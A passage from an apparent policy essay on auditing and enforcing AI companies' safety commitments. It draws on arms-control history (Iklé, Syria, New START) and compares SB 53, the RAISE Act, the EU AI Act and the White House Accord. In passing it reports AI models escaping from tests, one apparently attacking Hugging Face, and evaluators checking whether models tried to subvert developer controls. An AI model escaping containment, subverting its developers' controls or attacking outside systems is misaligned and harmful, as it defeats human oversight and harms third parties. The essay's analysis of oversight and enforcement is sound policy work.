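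OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily, but thinks it does not meet Altman's September pledge. Both points seem fair. Six people with four months and real training records could find a good deal that a test of the finished model would miss. But on Brundage and colleagues' scale, the OpenAI pilots look closest to a partial AAL-2, which assumes that the company is not hiding anything. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but it also falls short of AAL-3, which gives auditors the authority to examine any system or decision.

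Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around specific claims by the developer and try to verify or falsify each one in public. The OpenAI pilot partly follows this design. One claim Apollo will examine is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. One clear example in the logs would disprove this, but to confirm it Apollo would need nearly all the logs and a reliable way to recognise subversion in them.

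Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC. The public cannot tell which account is right, but if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn much less from interviews than the written terms suggest.

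## What follows when a breach is found

An evaluator who proves that an AI company has broken a commitment can publish the finding, but she usually has no power to make the company do anything about it.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem while the nuclear powers were discussing a test ban. In his 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He returned to the question in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection – What?*

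Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains that Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than that. Iklé doubted that the restorative kind would deter anyone, because a cheat would gain if undetected and lose nothing if caught.

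Suppose secret cheating is worth 100 to a state, and others have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If they respond only by restoring the balance, the state can expect

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10,

so cheating still pays. A penalty of just over 11 would make it a losing bet. Better detection would reduce the penalty needed, but could not replace it unless detection were certain.

Punishing a violation also burdens the injured state. Iklé thought that state would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and might hold back to protect other policies that mattered more to it. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he put little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short".

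After evidence of a breach is found and before a penalty can be imposed, someone has to establish who was responsible, and a body with authority has to agree that the act was a breach. Suppose the chance of success is 90 per cent for detection, 80 per cent for attribution, 50 per cent for the verdict and 50 per cent for the penalty. The violator then faces an 18 per cent chance of punishment. Perfect detection would raise this only to 20 per cent, while a body that was certain to reach a verdict would double it to 36 per cent.

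### Syria and the veto

The UN Security Council seemed to have settled the penalty for Syria in advance. In September 2013, after the attack on Ghouta, it decided that if Syria failed to give up its chemical weapons, it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force.

By late 2016 the joint inquiry of the UN and the OPCW had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks. In February 2017 Syria's ally Russia, joined by China, vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions. The inquiry later blamed the government for the April sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate, which shut it down.

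The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention restored some of this without the Security Council. In June 2018 they voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty that Wasil and colleagues also record. The suspension came four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack and did the Syrian government very little harm.

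The United States had already punished Syria about six months before the inquiry reported, firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. It struck again with Britain and France in April 2018, after a chemical attack on Douma. The first strike evidently did not deter the Syrian government for long, since the OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had carried out the Douma attack.

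Roberts described part of this problem in 2001. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, leaving the rest with little reason to join in punishing it. He also observed that some governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

### New START without inspectors

Russia's breach of New START needed no investigation, because a country that turns inspectors away does so openly. Both sides had paused inspections during the Covid pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and it also failed to attend the treaty's commission. According to Wasil and colleagues, the American government formally accused Russia of a violation in a January 2023 report, for the first time since the treaty took effect in 2011. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine as the main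 reason.

The dispute stalled at the third step. The commission could decide only by consensus, so it could not have ruled against Russia even if Russia had attended. The United States then withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. This response was restorative in Iklé's sense, since it left each side knowing less about the other and gave neither an advantage.

The United States could have punished Russia by deploying more warheads than the treaty allowed. Instead, both governments said they would keep to the limits. Washington had good reason to prefer an unverified limit to none, but this choice let Russia avoid inspections with only modest consequences. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

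All four steps have sometimes worked. After outsiders exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA found Iran in violation and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions helped produce the 2015 agreement, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. A penalty gives a government a reason to resume compliance only if the government expects that doing so will end the penalty.

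### Four conditions for an audit

A government can punish a company more easily than a rival state, because the company operates under its courts. But most AI audits so far depend on the company's consent. An audit can enforce a commitment only if it meets four conditions:

1. The text is fixed, so the company cannot rewrite it alone.
2. The auditor has a right of access, which the company cannot withdraw when the questions become awkward.
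3. A breach is recognisable, meaning that two competent auditors with the same evidence would probably agree on whether one had occurred.
4. The company does not control the consequence.

An audit that fails one of these criteria can still be useful. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had no power to punish anyone, but the public learned a great deal from it. If a company can ignore the result, though, the audit only informs other people, who then have to decide whether to act.

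### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause the development of more powerful models if the company could not make them safe enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules that would bind everyone.

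These are serious reasons. A pause by one company probably would do little good if its rivals caught up within months, and Anthropic changed the policy in public instead of quietly breaking it. It also added regular risk reports, which gave outsiders more to examine. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is also when it has the strongest motive to change the pledge. An auditor checking Anthropic's conduct would have had a pause rule to apply in January and a much weaker one in March, and would have found no breach in either month.

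The New START treaty allowed either side to withdraw, but only after three months' notice. A company could similarly promise to announce any weakening of its policy six months before it took effect. This would give regulators and customers time to object, and competitors time to offer a matching promise. Six months is a long time in AI, so a company might reasonably want an exception for rules that had become pointless or harmful. But if the company could grant itself that exception, it could avoid the notice period whenever it wanted.

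### What the laws provide

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This allows the state's attorney general to sue a company for breaking its own rules. But the company can change those rules substantially as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a promise is enforceable only while it remains in the framework.

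New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on what developers publish and report. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on access. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, first asks a company for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access, which can include source code, or face a fine.

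A European Commission regulation sets out the procedure for these examinations and for fines. Under an earlier draft, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission could also demand access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

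The table compares these laws with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It lists the state penalties as they stood when the governors signed the acts.

| Instrument | Who inspects | Access | Maximum penalty | From when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 | Lawyers dispute whether it covers tests before release |
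| California SB 53 | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | The company can rewrite its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Published frameworks and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | The evidence comes mostly from the company |
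| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Whatever the company agrees to | None in the text | Signed 29 September 2026; auditor due by 31 December | The company controls nearly everything |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the highest European fine would cost it about 11 days' revenue and a $1 million fine in California would cost it about 26 minutes' revenue. If a required safety test would delay a profitable model by a week, the Californian fine alone would not deter the company from skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over evidence, which may worry it more than the fine.

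### Europe's first attempt

The European powers are the strongest in the table, but the AI Office is still at the first step, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests.

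Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Even with a right of access, inspectors need this kind of information to know what to ask for.

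The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that it applies to these incidents. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case.

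The official's reading makes sense if the purpose is to protect people in Europe, since a model that attacks them does much the same harm whether or not it is on sale. But a company could argue that an escape does not put a model on the market, and a court may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, the rules would apply only after the escape, so they would do little to help inspectors find a poorly contained test beforehand.

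Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. A month later, Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and formal investigations were possible. A few months of questions is not unusual for a new regulator, so it is too early to conclude that the European system does not work.

### "We believe each company should"

The White House Accord is a one-page document with four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of it all. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

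In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares the Accord with the agreements his team negotiated at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS can allow a foreign investment on condition that the companies protect national security. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable.

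The former official objects most to the words "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Nobody can prove that a company has breached a belief, and "should" describes what would be right without committing the company to do it. He would replace these words with "will" or "shall". The Accord uses "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and discuss standards.

This criticism is mostly right but slightly too strong. At the end of the full text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories say they "are committed to doing this". A company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken its word. But a company could keep its word by doing very little, and the CFIUS test helps to show how.

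The Accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the term, so controls that do little to reduce the risk might qualify. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. An outsider could verify that a company had an auditor and a board committee, but could not easily verify that either was effective.

Monitoring the Accord would require a regular flow of information to the government. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Accord does not require companies to report problems to regulators and sets no deadlines for doing so. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in October is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

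The largest gap is in enforcement. CFIUS can refuse to approve a deal and can fine the companies afterwards. In 2024 it announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking an agreement connected with its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of it promptly. Under the Accord, the companies do not need the government's approval for anything.

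CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for their commitments. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The dates make some failures easy to recognise, but they do not change who chooses the auditor or what happens if a company misses a deadline.

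A CFIUS lawyer would probably want each company to promise to give a named auditor access to every model above a stated size and to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, with a set fine for each failure. Lee and Hedlin would also have an industry body or government agency select and pay the auditors, which would deal with the conflict of interest found in Gujarat.

### The case for a voluntary accord

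Supporters of the Accord can argue first that it moves faster than legislation. Federal bills on incident reporting and frontier models have stalled in Congress, while the Accord's first deadline for auditors comes about three months after the signing. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), called it a significant step that every major American lab had committed to several layers of review. The Accord also has commitments from companies such as Meta and Nvidia, which, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, have not promised to embed outside evaluators.

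Another argument for a voluntary agreement is that nobody yet knows how best to audit an AI company. A law passed this year might require tests that models can already recognise, and Congress could take years to correct it. Under a voluntary agreement, companies and auditors can try several methods, and legislators can later adopt the ones that work. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law.

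Voluntary promises can also have legal effects. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deception if it breaks a public promise. The Securities and Exchange Commission might also take action against a listed company that had misled investors. Customers and government buyers could copy the four layers into their contracts, and courts could come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that did not sign.

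How much this helps depends on what a company says. A court would struggle to find deception in a company's stated belief about what companies should do. But if a company announced that an independent auditor had examined all its models when the auditor had seen only two, that would be a false statement of fact. The more details companies publish, the more legal risk they take on, which gives them a reason to publish little.

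The standard of care could also work in the companies' favour. If courts judge reasonable conduct by what the industry normally does, and the six signatories decide among themselves what that is, they will have helped write the rule that applies to them. This is a good reason for someone else to take part in the meetings on standards. Outsiders would also need to see the resulting standards. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the American government was withholding its own rules for frontier models from the public, which does not set a good example.

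The Accord is useful as a first draft of a law but is a poor substitute for one. Its value will be easier to judge in January 2027, when each company should be able to name its auditor and explain who pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who receives the report.
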